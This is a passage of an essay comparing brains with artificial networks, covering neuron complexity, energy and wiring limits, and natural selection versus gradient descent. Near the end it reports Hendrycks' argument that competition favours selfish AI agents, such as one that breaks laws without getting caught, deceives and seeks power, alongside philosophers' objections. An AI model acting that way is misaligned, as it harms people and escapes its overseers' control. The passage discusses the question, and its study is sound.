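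A second *Science* study, from October 2026, tested whether dendrites affect what the cell does. Xu Ninglong's group in Shanghai trained mice to classify sounds as high or low and moved the boundary between the two without warning, so the mice had to infer the current rule from their rewards. 江 and 郑 (2026), in *新研究证实树突计算为认知灵活性在细胞层面信息处理基础*, report that the upper dendrites of neurons in the auditory cortex mainly reflected the inferred rule, while the cell bodies mainly reflected the sound. Both also carried information about the animal's choice. When the researchers suppressed the dendrites with light, the choice signal in the cell bodies weakened, so the dendrites were contributing to the cell's output.

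*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion from recordings of whole populations of neurons. For each neuron, Lynn measured how often it was active and how often it was active at the same time as each of the others. He then looked for the model that matches these measurements while assuming nothing about combinations of inputs. That model is an artificial unit with a logistic function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The number is the probability that the neuron is active, and each input is 1 if that input neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Such a model explains none of the variation in a cell that computes XOR on its two inputs, so it should do badly if neurons often compute functions like XOR.

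It did very well. The table gives results for the typical neuron. "Variability" means how uncertain we would be about the neuron's activity if we knew nothing about its inputs.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs needed | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus, running on a virtual track | 1,485 | 214 | Over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
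| Roundworm, moving freely | 128 | 5 | 62% |

In the hippocampus, the models also predicted 99.85% of the correlations among groups of three neurons, though they had no information about such groups. Lynn concludes that simple artificial models describe most neurons, despite the cells' intricacy.

This is strong evidence about the activity of populations, but weaker evidence about how a single cell works. Lynn didn't know which neurons were connected, so he chose as inputs those whose activity best predicted the cell's. If a neuron computes XOR from two inputs and another recorded neuron computes the same thing, the other neuron's activity will predict the first's almost perfectly, and the first will look like a simple unit. Cortical neurons carry a lot of overlapping information, so this could happen often. The models explained least in the roundworm, the animal for which Lynn had nearly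 all of the real inputs, although with so few neurons there were also fewer good predictors to choose from.

The studies also used different time scales. Lynn counted a neuron as active or silent in windows of 33 milliseconds in the hippocampus and about 670 in the visual cortex, whereas Beniaguev's networks had to predict firing to the millisecond. Longer windows obscure the exact timing that dendrites respond to.

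Even without these problems, Lynn's results would be compatible with the XOR and TwinProp results. A neuron may be capable of elaborate computations but rarely receive the patterns of input that require them. The recordings from Losonczy's group suggest when the extra capacity might matter, since the dendrites acted independently mainly when something in the environment had changed. A cell can also be hard to copy to the millisecond even if the details that make it hard have little effect on what the animal does.

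### Comparing brains and networks by size

Comparisons of brains with AI systems sometimes treat one neuron as one artificial unit. This undercounts the human brain, because at least the pyramidal neurons among its roughly 86 billion neurons can do things that a single unit cannot. Nobody can reliably say how many units equal one neuron. The number could be six or several thousand, depending on the model used to imitate the neuron, and a neuron may seldom use its full abilities. Comparing synapses with weights makes somewhat more sense, since a cell with thousands of synapses then counts for more than a cell with a hundred. Even so, the best ELM neuron needed about six adjustable parameters per input.

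The artificial unit to compare with a neuron isn't fixed either. Transformers, for example, have attention steps that multiply signals together, so their computations are much more complex than a single layer of weighted sums.

Neuroscientists sometimes describe a neuron as a neural network. If so, a large enough network of simple units can do what the neuron does. Beniaguev's result shows that enough artificial units can imitate a neuron to the millisecond, at least in simulation, though people often cite it as evidence of how far a single unit falls short of a real neuron.

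One could still object that imitation may be possible in principle but hopelessly wasteful. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested this by building networks out of ELM neurons. They fixed the total number of adjustable parameters, P, and varied how they spent it:

P = N × (kₑ + k_c)

where N is the number of neurons, kₑ is the number of parameters inside each neuron, and k_c is the number for its connections. More neurons therefore meant simpler or less connected ones.

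The networks learned either to add two spoken digits or to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. On both tasks, networks with neurons of intermediate complexity did better than those with many very simple neurons or a few very complex ones. When the researchers quadrupled the parameter limit on the text task, the best network grew from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Intermediate complexity was also best when they limited computing time instead of parameters.

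These results give some support to the idea that brains benefit from complex cells, and they suggest that AI designers may not have found the most efficient unit. But the networks were tiny by current AI standards, and the choice of unit affected how well they did with the same resources, not whether they could do the task at all. When Spieler, Martius and Levina added more neurons of the same kind, performance kept improving.

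Complexity inside neurons can also make up for less careful wiring between them. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) compared networks in which each neuron received related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, with networks in which each neuron received the same number of inputs chosen at random. The orderly wiring helped when the neurons were simple, but its advantage shrank as they became more complex, and for recognising spoken digits it disappeared.

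Evolution may have been more constrained, because every extra neuron takes up space in the skull and uses energy. Making each neuron more capable may have required fewer resources than adding more neurons. If that is why neurons are complex, their complexity reflects limits on space and energy at least as much as the requirements of intelligence.

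## Measurements of energy, size and wiring

An animal's brain must fit inside its head and run on the food the animal can find. Some features that intelligent animals share may be ways of coping with these limits, in which case a machine with plenty of power and space would not need them.

### The limits on a brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its oxygen (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026, *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*). Most of the brain's energy goes to signals between neurons, and the brain saves little energy by resting. Energy production in the visual cortex rises by only 8–12% when a person looks at something (Herculano-Houzel, 2011, *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*).

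Herculano-Houzel uses the orangutan to show how tight this energy budget can be. Orangutans spend four to five hours a day feeding, but when fruit is scarce, females take in at most about 1,800 kilocalories a day and lose weight. She estimates that the brain uses 180 of those kilocalories. An orangutan with twice as many neurons would have to find another 180 a day, and she suggests that our ancestors could get enough energy for such an increase only once they cooked their food.

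The brain's share of resting energy use varies a great deal between animals, even closely related ones. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, measured the energy use of whole workers and of isolated brains in eleven ant species. The brain's share was 6% in the species with the largest workers and 38% in the species with the smallest. Species on more recent branches of the family tree tended to use less energy per gram of brain, so the rate at which brain tissue uses energy can evolve.

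Flying animals also have to lift the weight of their brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, attributes the light, densely packed brains of birds to the demands of flight, which is plausible but unproven. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) mentions another possibility, that small neurons came first and mammals later changed.

Wiring takes up space too. Linking each of a human brain's 86 billion neurons directly to all the others would take about 7 × 10²¹ connections. If every connection had its own fibre, a centimetre long and a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, the fibres would fill more than 200 Olympic swimming pools. Each neuron therefore connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, mostly nearby ones.

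Long connections are also slow. In a thin bare fibre, a signal moving at one metre per second takes 100 milliseconds to travel ten centimetres. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more space. Myelin, a fatty insulation around the fibre, speeds up signals and saves energy. Szegedi and colleagues report that 60–80% of one class of fast inhibitory neurons have some myelin in the human cortex, compared with 25–40% in mice, which they see as an adaptation to longer distances.

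### How many neurons fit in a gram

Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in more than two dozen bird species using the method that Kverková's team later extended to reptiles. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and corvids had an unusually large share of their neurons in the forebrain. A macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, although its brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

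Neuroanatomists had expected neurons to get larger as brains grew, because the neurons would have to reach further. This mostly doesn't happen in birds, Herculano-Houzel told Vanderbilt, because the great majority of their neurons stay small and locally connected, and only a few grow large enough for long connections. In parrots, songbirds and primates, a brain twice as heavy has about twice as many neurons, according to *Apes, feathered apes and pigeons* (2017), but in other mammals it has less than twice as many.

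These neuron counts help explain a result that Chappell describes. Experimenters taught animals to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube, then swapped in a transparent one. An animal that reached straight for the visible food hit the wall. Ravens avoided this mistake as often as chimpanzees, whose brains have more than 25 times the volume but only about six times as many neurons in the pallium. The neuron counts still differ, though, and a single test of self-control is weak evidence that two species are equally intelligent. Some of the other birds improved with practice, which suggests that familiarity with transparent objects also matters.

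A crow's brain is light but contains many neurons, so its low weight does not show that an intelligent machine would need little hardware.

### How much fuel a neuron uses

Researchers measure the brain's fuel use by injecting a radioactive tracer similar to glucose. Cells take the tracer in but can't break it down completely, so the more glucose a region uses, the more tracer builds up there. Dividing the glucose used per gram of brain by the number of neurons per gram gives an average per neuron, which includes the fuel that other cells use to support the neurons.

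Herculano-Houzel calculated glucose use per neuron for the six mammals, three rodents and three primates, that had data on both glucose use and number of neurons. The number of neurons varied 1,213-fold between them, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold. She concluded that energy use per neuron is nearly fixed in mammals, so each additional billion neurons requires about six kilocalories a day, whatever the size of the brain.

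Bird neurons use less energy than mammalian neurons. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) scanned pigeons both awake and under anaesthetic. The table compares the awake pigeons with Herculano-Houzel's mammals. The pigeon's neuron density can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Animal | Glucose per gram of brain (micromoles a minute) | Neurons per gram (millions) | Glucose per neuron (billionths of a micromole a minute) |
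|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.89 | 170 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 0.68 | 111 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 0.60 | 85 | 7.0 |
| Macaque | 0.36 | 73 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 0.44 | 73 | 6.0 |
| Human | 0.31 | 57 | 5.4 |
| Pigeon | 0.27 | About 147 | 1.9 |

Among the mammals, brain tissue with more neurons per gram generally uses more glucose per gram, so the last column varies little. Pigeon brain tissue has nearly as many neurons per gram as mouse tissue but uses less glucose per gram than human tissue. At the pigeon's rate, a billion neurons would need about two kilocalories a day instead of six.

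Nobody knows why pigeon neurons use so much less energy than mammalian neurons. Pigeon neurons are small, and in Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, Herculano-Houzel says the difference is "exactly the math you'd expect" from how densely birds pack them. Her own findings in mammals make that hard to accept as the whole explanation, since mouse neurons are packed three times as densely as human neurons but each uses almost the same amount of glucose. Onur Güntürkün, who co-wrote the pigeon study, also thinks size can't explain all of the difference. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), he suggests that birds' higher body temperature may contribute, along with other factors that are "currently completely unknown".

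The result comes from ten pigeons, and the neuron density came from the 2016 counts rather than from the scanned birds. The tracer also behaves differently in birds. *Behavioral neuroimaging in birds using PET* (2019) found that the amount in the brain falls steadily after an early peak, perhaps because birds' cells turn the trapped tracer back into a form that can escape. Von Eugen's team fitted a model of how the tracer enters and leaves the tissue, which should correct for this if the model suits birds.

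Crows and parrots, the birds that people cite as evidence of convergent intelligence, may well differ from pigeons in how much energy they use per neuron. In the mammals Herculano-Houzel studied, an average neuron in the cortex used about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. If forebrain neurons also use more energy than other neurons in birds, a crow would use more per neuron than a pigeon, because a larger share of its neurons is in the forebrain.

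Still, the pigeon is enough to show that physics does not require the energy budget found in the six mammals. Their budgets agreed closely because they were all mammals.

### Limits on artificial networks

An artificial unit has no location. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) points out that standard recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back in at the next time step, leave out the units' positions and the resources needed to wire them together. A connection between any two units takes one weight and one multiplication. In a transformer, the attention step lets each word draw on any earlier word in the input, using the same arithmetic whether that word is 10 or 10,000 places back.

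Money, chips and electricity limit the size of these networks. A company can raise these limits by spending or borrowing more, but an orangutan has no comparable way to get more calories.

Herculano-Houzel estimates that the human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, equivalent to a steady 25 watts. Over 20 years, that is about 4.4 megawatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of chip time, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. That is as much as 22 gigawatt-hours, or what 5,000 brains use in 20 years.

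It would be easy to read too much into that ratio.

 

The brain's 25 watts also power sight, balance and breathing, but exclude the energy used by the rest of the body, which the brain needs to function. The chips' figure excludes cooling, failed experiments and the energy used by the brains of everyone who wrote the training text. A network is trained once and can then run as any number of copies, while every human has to learn from the beginning. A server with eight of those chips draws as much power as 224 brains, but it can hold many conversations at once.

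### Charging a network for its wiring

Researchers can test which features of brains come from limits on energy, size and wiring by imposing those limits on artificial networks. Most of these experiments study modularity, a feature of brains in which units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. If artificial networks become modular only when their wiring is limited, then the limit produces modularity, and we have no reason to expect it in a system without the limit.

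In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced spatially embedded recurrent networks, whose units have fixed positions in a three-dimensional space. Training reduces both the error on a task and a penalty for strong connections between distant units. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) write in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* that the networks still performed well and became sparse, modular and "small-world", meaning that most links are local but a few shortcuts keep every unit within a few steps of the rest.

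Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, tried a similar charge on many kinds of network and task. Training minimised

L = E + η × Σ |wᵢⱼ| × dᵢⱼ

where E is the error on the task, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and η sets how much wiring costs. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 costs the same as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. Their main networks had 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle, with fewer than 10% of the possible connections. During training, an algorithm repeatedly removed some connections and added the same number of new ones, favouring short ones. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and telling from sensor readings whether a person was walking, sitting or falling.

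As η rose from a very low value, accuracy on the activity task rose or held steady, then fell. Modularity rose and fell with it, peaking near the settings where accuracy was best. One network trained with the wiring penalty divided into four clear modules, while its counterpart trained without the penalty had only indistinct ones. The two had the same number of connections, so sparseness alone does not explain the difference. A general pressure towards small weights does not explain it either, because one of the three rewiring algorithms applied that pressure with or without the penalty, and adding the penalty still increased modularity.

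The usual measure of modularity, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. With four equal modules and 80% of connections inside them, Q is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. However, geometry can produce a high Q without any learning. If each of 131 units on a circle connects only to its 11 nearest neighbours on either side, dividing the circle into four arcs gives a Q of about 0.57. Any penalty that shortens connections will push a network some way towards that arrangement.

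For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' lesion tests are more informative than Q. The researchers deleted one module at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. The losses were more uneven across tasks in networks trained with a penalty on wiring, which means that their modules had become more specialised.

The team also placed units at the positions of real neurons, using the 279 connected neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and 177 from a sea squirt larva. At intermediate values of η, the networks' connection lengths were close to the animals', with no loss of accuracy. Some agreement is expected because raising η shortens the connections and the researchers could search for the best-fitting value. But the match supports the view that a trade-off between wiring and performance shaped these nervous systems.

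### Whether modules need a wiring charge

Other experiments suggest that modularity does not come only from pressure to shorten wiring. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, by Liu, Khona and colleagues, starts from the finding that recurrent networks trained on many tasks form functional modules, groups of units that each specialise in a computation several tasks share. These networks had no penalty on connection length, and they lacked anatomical modularity, in which the units of a group also sit close together. When Liu and colleagues used a training method that encourages local connections, functional and anatomical modules emerged together.

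A varied set of tasks can be enough to produce a division of labour, while the penalty on connection length determines where the specialised units are and how tightly they connect. The penalty's role is close to true by definition, because units without positions can't be near each other. Sheeran (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, likewise found that the wiring constraint produces a particular, highly ordered kind of modularity that baseline networks did not show.

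Shakiba and colleagues separated modularity from performance. They built eleven versions of a recurrent network, some with units at the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and some with starting weights based on those neurons' recorded activity. Each version learned three simple decision tasks, such as judging the main direction of a noisy stimulus. The most modular versions had a modularity score (Q) of 0.4 to 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for weakly constrained ones.

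One of those highly modular versions did badly on two of the three tasks. A version with a different formula for how easily units communicate was much less modular but scored 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1%, slightly better on every task than its highly modular counterpart. So modularity was neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on these tasks. The starting weights made the largest difference, and they came from a mouse, so the success of these networks isn't independent evidence that learning systems converge on brain-like solutions.

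These networks are all tiny, and their tasks are easy. A network that has to learn thousands of skills without overwriting old ones might benefit from modules far more than one that sorts seven activities. The experiments make it likely that the brain's modules are compact and local in large part because brains need to limit their wiring. They don't settle whether some looser division of labour is useful to any capable system, though Liu and colleagues' starting point suggests that it may be.

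### The cost of moving data

A defender of the convergence argument can reply that sending signals over a distance uses resources in computers too. Zhang and colleagues note that engineers have used total wire length to measure a circuit's complexity. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it, and sending it to another machine adds delay. If brains are modular because communication uses so many resources, large AI systems meet that condition too, and step 3 of the argument holds for modularity after all.

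The way companies build their models provides some evidence for this. Many large language models contain "experts", blocks of units of which only a few process any given word fragment. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has its experts spread over many machines. To reduce traffic between machines, its developers limited each word fragment to experts on at most four machines.

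But people designed those blocks. The error that gradient descent reduces does not normally include the energy needed to move data, so that energy influences the network through engineers' decisions rather than through training, and engineers know that brains are modular. The energy also depends on distance in a different way. In a brain it rises gradually with the length of the fibre, which favours connections between neighbours. In a data centre it rises sharply when data leaves a chip or a machine but is nearly constant within each, which favours a few large blocks, each densely connected inside. Developers can also move those boundaries by buying larger chips or faster links.

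## Optimisation theory: natural selection compared with gradient descent

Limits on energy and space rule out some brain designs but leave many possible. Which of these appears depends on the optimisation process, which is natural selection for all animal brains and gradient descent for nearly all large artificial networks. If the two processes tend to find the same solutions, animals are a better guide to AI than Karpathy thinks.

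### The two update rules

Biologists usually describe selection on several traits at once with an equation from the geneticist Russell Lande. It looks much like the rule for gradient descent.

| | Training | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Δθ = −η∇L | Δz̄ = Gβ |
| What changes | θ, all the weights of one network | z̄, the average of each trait in a population |
| Slope | ∇L, how fast the error L rises as each weight rises | β, how fast fitness rises as each average rises |
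| Multiplier | η, a step size that engineers choose | G, the heritable variation in the traits |
| One step | One batch of training examples | One generation |

The symbol Δ means "change in". Fitness here is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines β, for a single trait, as the derivative of the logarithm of the population's mean fitness. Selection therefore follows a gradient too. Only the training rule has a minus sign, because training lowers an error while selection raises fitness.

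The main difference is G, a table of numbers. Its diagonal gives the heritable variation in each trait, and the other entries give how far two traits vary together. Suppose a bird's beak length and beak depth each have a heritable variation of 1, and the two vary together by 0.8. Selection favours longer beaks (a slope of 0.1) and slightly shallower ones (−0.05). Then

change in length = 1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.06

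change in depth = 0.8 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.03

Selection for longer beaks can also make them deeper, even when selection favours shallower ones, because the same genes increase both length and depth. Similarly, brain size could grow in González-Forero's model without direct selection on it, because the genes that increased it also affected a trait under selection.

*A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* describes G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances, as deflecting a population away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest. The population still evolves towards higher fitness, but rarely by the steepest route, and a trait without heritable variation can't respond to selection at all. The simplest form of gradient descent, by contrast, multiplies every slope by the same learning rate, η. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine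 Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) explains that some training methods do reshape the gradient with a matrix. But engineers choose that matrix to speed up training, whereas G depends on which mutations happened to arise and survive.

Lande's equation is an approximation. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) points out that this kind of prediction relies on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, which nobody can observe directly. The equation also leaves out chance, which matters a good deal in small populations.

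### Evolution as noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closer link. They start with a single network and repeatedly mutate it by adding a small random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with an average of zero and a spread of σ. In the strictest version, they keep the mutated network only if its error is no higher than before. For very small mutations, the average change per attempt is

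average Δθ = −(σ/√(2π)) × ∇L/|∇L|

where |∇L| is the length of the gradient, so dividing by it leaves only the direction. On average the network moves about 0.4σ straight down the steepest slope, although nobody has calculated the slope.

This works because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. If the mutations are small enough, one of the two lowers the error and the other raises it. When selection keeps only the helpful one of each pair, the sideways movements cancel out over many attempts and the downhill movements add up. A milder form of selection that sometimes accepts harmful mutations gives ordinary gradient descent on average.

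Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a wave. The average of 1,000 evolved runs closely followed gradient descent. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, averaging 100 runs produced almost the same network as gradient descent. The match broke down when the mutations were larger.

This gives the convergence argument some support, since blind mutation and selection needn't produce different results from gradient descent. But the proof assumes tiny mutations that act directly on the weights, and an error measure that depends only on those weights. It also describes the average of many runs, whereas life on Earth has had only one, and it leaves out populations, sex and genomes. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary methods don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

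### Searching in a billion dimensions

Even where the two methods agree on average, gradient descent is much faster. A network with d weights can change in d independent directions. If we split a random mutation of length 1 into parts along d perpendicular directions, one of which is the direction of steepest change (the gradient), the squares of those parts add up to 1 and so average 1/d. The part along the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√d.

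The average progress is even smaller because the strict rule rejects half of all mutations. A mutation is about σ√d long and gains 0.4σ on average, or 0.4/√d of its length.

| Number of weights | Typical alignment with the gradient | Average progress, as a share of the mutation's length | Mutations needed to match one gradient step of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 79 |
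| 1 billion | 0.0032% | 0.0013% | 79,000 |

By the time the billion-weight network had made that much progress, it would also have drifted about 200 times as far sideways. This drift would do no harm on a perfectly even slope, but on a curved one it usually raises the error, so the mutations have to be very small.

Gradient descent doesn't need to test each weight separately, because backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, works backwards through the network and finds the slope for every weight in one pass. García Fernández and colleagues note that this takes roughly as much computation as running the network, however many weights it has. Changing one weight at a time to measure the slopes would take a billion trials for a network with a billion weights.

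A population can do better than a single mutating network. Evolution strategies test many random variants at once and move the weights towards an average of the mutations, counting the successful ones most. García Fernández and colleagues explain that this average approximates the gradient. On an even slope, 1,000 variants give an estimate that is about 71% aligned with the gradient if the network has 1,000 weights, but about 0.1% aligned if it has a billion.

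Evolution strategies work better on large language models than those figures suggest. In 2025 researchers at Cognizant used them to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights, testing only 30 variants at a time, and beat standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. This is probably because most small changes to a pretrained model hardly affect its performance on the task, so sideways movement does little damage and the search effectively takes place in far fewer dimensions. However, the models had already been pretrained by gradient descent, so the result is not evidence that evolution could have produced them from random weights.

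Evolution did not have to search in as many dimensions as a brain has synapses either, because it never adjusts synapses one by one.

### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four and takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold about 6 billion bits. *Lost in translation* compares this with the content of an old compact disc. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and storing even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

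One bit is also too few to specify a connection in the human brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that identifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing every connection would then take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome, even without recording the connections' strengths. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm *C. elegans* does not face it, because its genome has ample room to list every connection among its 302 neurons.

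In larger brains the genome must instead contain rules for growing connections, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" or "connect to cells that carry this marker". These rules can still encode quite specific behaviour. Zador describes related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different shapes. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows shaped like those of their biological parents.

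Selection acts on a genome, the genome guides the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns. A single mutation can alter millions of connections together but cannot correct one synapse among trillions and leave the rest alone. Gradient descent adjusts every weight individually at every step. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that modern machine learning closely resembles the standard twentieth-century theory of evolution, which described gradual shifts in populations and paid little attention to how bodies develop. The resemblance between natural selection and gradient descent as update rules also depends on leaving out development.

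### What compression does to a network

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how such a bottleneck would affect an artificial network. They used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Given labels for any two units in the larger network, the small one outputs the weight of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's outputs, and repeated the cycle.

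The rebuilt networks could do their tasks before any further training:

| Task (guessing gives 10%) | Compression | Accuracy when rebuilt | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In two video games, networks still started at close to full skill after being compressed several hundred-fold, and in one of the games after being compressed about 3,500-fold.

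Compression improved the networks' starting performance but did not make them learn faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Compression also did not reliably capture anything general. A network rebuilt from the digit "genome" learned to sort pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers was more successful. In that case, the compressed description worked as well as copying all the weights, and for the first layer alone it worked better.

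In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned rewards for running forwards. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back. With compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues more generally that a genome filters out bizarre "alien errors". If that is right, animals have a safeguard against strange solutions that ordinary training lacks, and their behaviour would be a poor guide to how AI systems fail.

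The cheetah experiment is weak support for so broad a claim. The compression was only about fivefold, and the learning curves came from four training runs. Ordinary networks are also fairly compressible, since engineers can often remove 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. Shuvaev and colleagues tested the effect of compression rather than natural selection, because they used gradient descent for both the "genome" and the network, and let the genome incorporate what the network had learned, which real genomes can't do.

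*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports another possible benefit. The team built networks out of repeated modules and trained them on memory tasks, such as telling whether the last n digits of a sequence contained an odd number of ones. With modules of 60 units, handling every n up to 40 takes about 137,000 connections between modules. A small network with a few thousand parameters could generate them all. With modules of fewer than 60 units, networks with generated connections also withstood random disturbances better than networks without them. But the team disturbed both kinds of network by the same absolute amount, although their weights differed in scale, which may explain part of the advantage.

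*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who instead used an evolutionary search that changed only the probabilities of connections between types of neuron. The resulting networks had some innate ability to control movement. This suggests that blind search can find a few general wiring rules that produce useful behaviour, at least for simple tasks.

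### What each process rewards

Two identical search methods will produce different results if they optimise for different things. In pretraining, the error measures how well a network predicts a fixed collection of text. Fitness has no such fixed scale, because it depends on the weather, the food supply, and other animals that are also evolving. For example, a jay's method of hiding food becomes less valuable as thieves get better at finding the food. Biologists therefore have to re-estimate the selection gradient, β, as conditions change.

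The task can change during AI training as well as during evolution, so this difference is partly one of degree. When AI systems train against each other, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did, each one's improvement changes the task for the others. Developers also revise rewards as models learn to exploit them.

The scope of the optimisation target matters more than whether the target changes. Fitness covers everything that affects how many descendants an animal leaves, from resisting disease to attracting a mate, whereas the training error includes only what the developers measure. Survival affects fitness because an animal that dies young leaves fewer offspring, but merely existing for longer does not lower a network's error.

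However, we can't infer motives directly from the target of either natural selection or gradient descent. Animals mostly seek food, safety and sex, not as many descendants as possible. Selection favoured those motives because they tended to go along with having descendants. A trained network may likewise pursue something that merely accompanied its rewards in training. The difference in targets is a good reason to doubt that AI will have an animal's set of drives, but it doesn't show which drives AI will have instead.

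### Architecture search as a second loop

Training may be the wrong thing to compare with evolution. Zador points out that a network starting from random weights has to acquire both what evolution built into an animal and what the animal learns in its lifetime. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for the usual training method as "supervised learning". He describes animals as the product of two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and learning as the inner one.

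AI development arguably has an outer loop too. Researchers try out designs, keep those that train well, and base the next designs on them. Some automate this process, which is called architecture search. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) goes further and evolves the rules by which a network changes its own connections. On this view, a model's code corresponds to the genome, and its training corresponds to an animal's learning. The code is tiny compared with the weights that training produces, so it too is a bottleneck.

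But evolution's outer loop ran for hundreds of millions of years on vast numbers of animals, whereas a company can afford to train only a few models at full size. Researchers make up for this by choosing changes they have reason to think will help. In AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to computer programs and automated tests select the best. One of its discoveries cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Even in this largely automatic search, the proposed changes come from a model that learned from human code.

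Developers also borrow ideas from the brain, so a brain-like result would not be independent evidence of convergence. They can bypass the bottleneck too, and often do, by starting a new model from an older one's trained weights, while an animal inherits only a genome and has to grow its brain anew. Their outer loop selects for accuracy, speed and low running costs. The objection therefore shows that AI development has a counterpart to evolution, but not that it meets the conditions under which animals evolved their traits.

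### Whether AI development is natural selection

Companies and users also choose among finished AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this makes AI development a case of natural selection in the literal sense. He relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- *Variation:* individuals differ.
- *Retention:* later versions resemble earlier ones.
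- *Differential fitness:* some variants spread more than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes or living things. AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old designs and data, and some systems attract far more users than others. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could be very short, so selection could work much faster than it does in animals.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over a person's job often is too. Hendrycks imagines companies competing by giving AI agents more freedom and weaker rules. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must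 never break it, so it will tend to outperform its rivals and spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word "selfish" even for systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AI.

The definition is broad enough to include harmless products, such as a pocket calculator that replaced a clerk. To extend his argument to systems that deceive people and seek power, Hendrycks needs to show that competition rewards those traits in particular.

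In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. They draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, in which processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and changes are small and unplanned. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from many rivals at once, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and choose changes for their expected effects.

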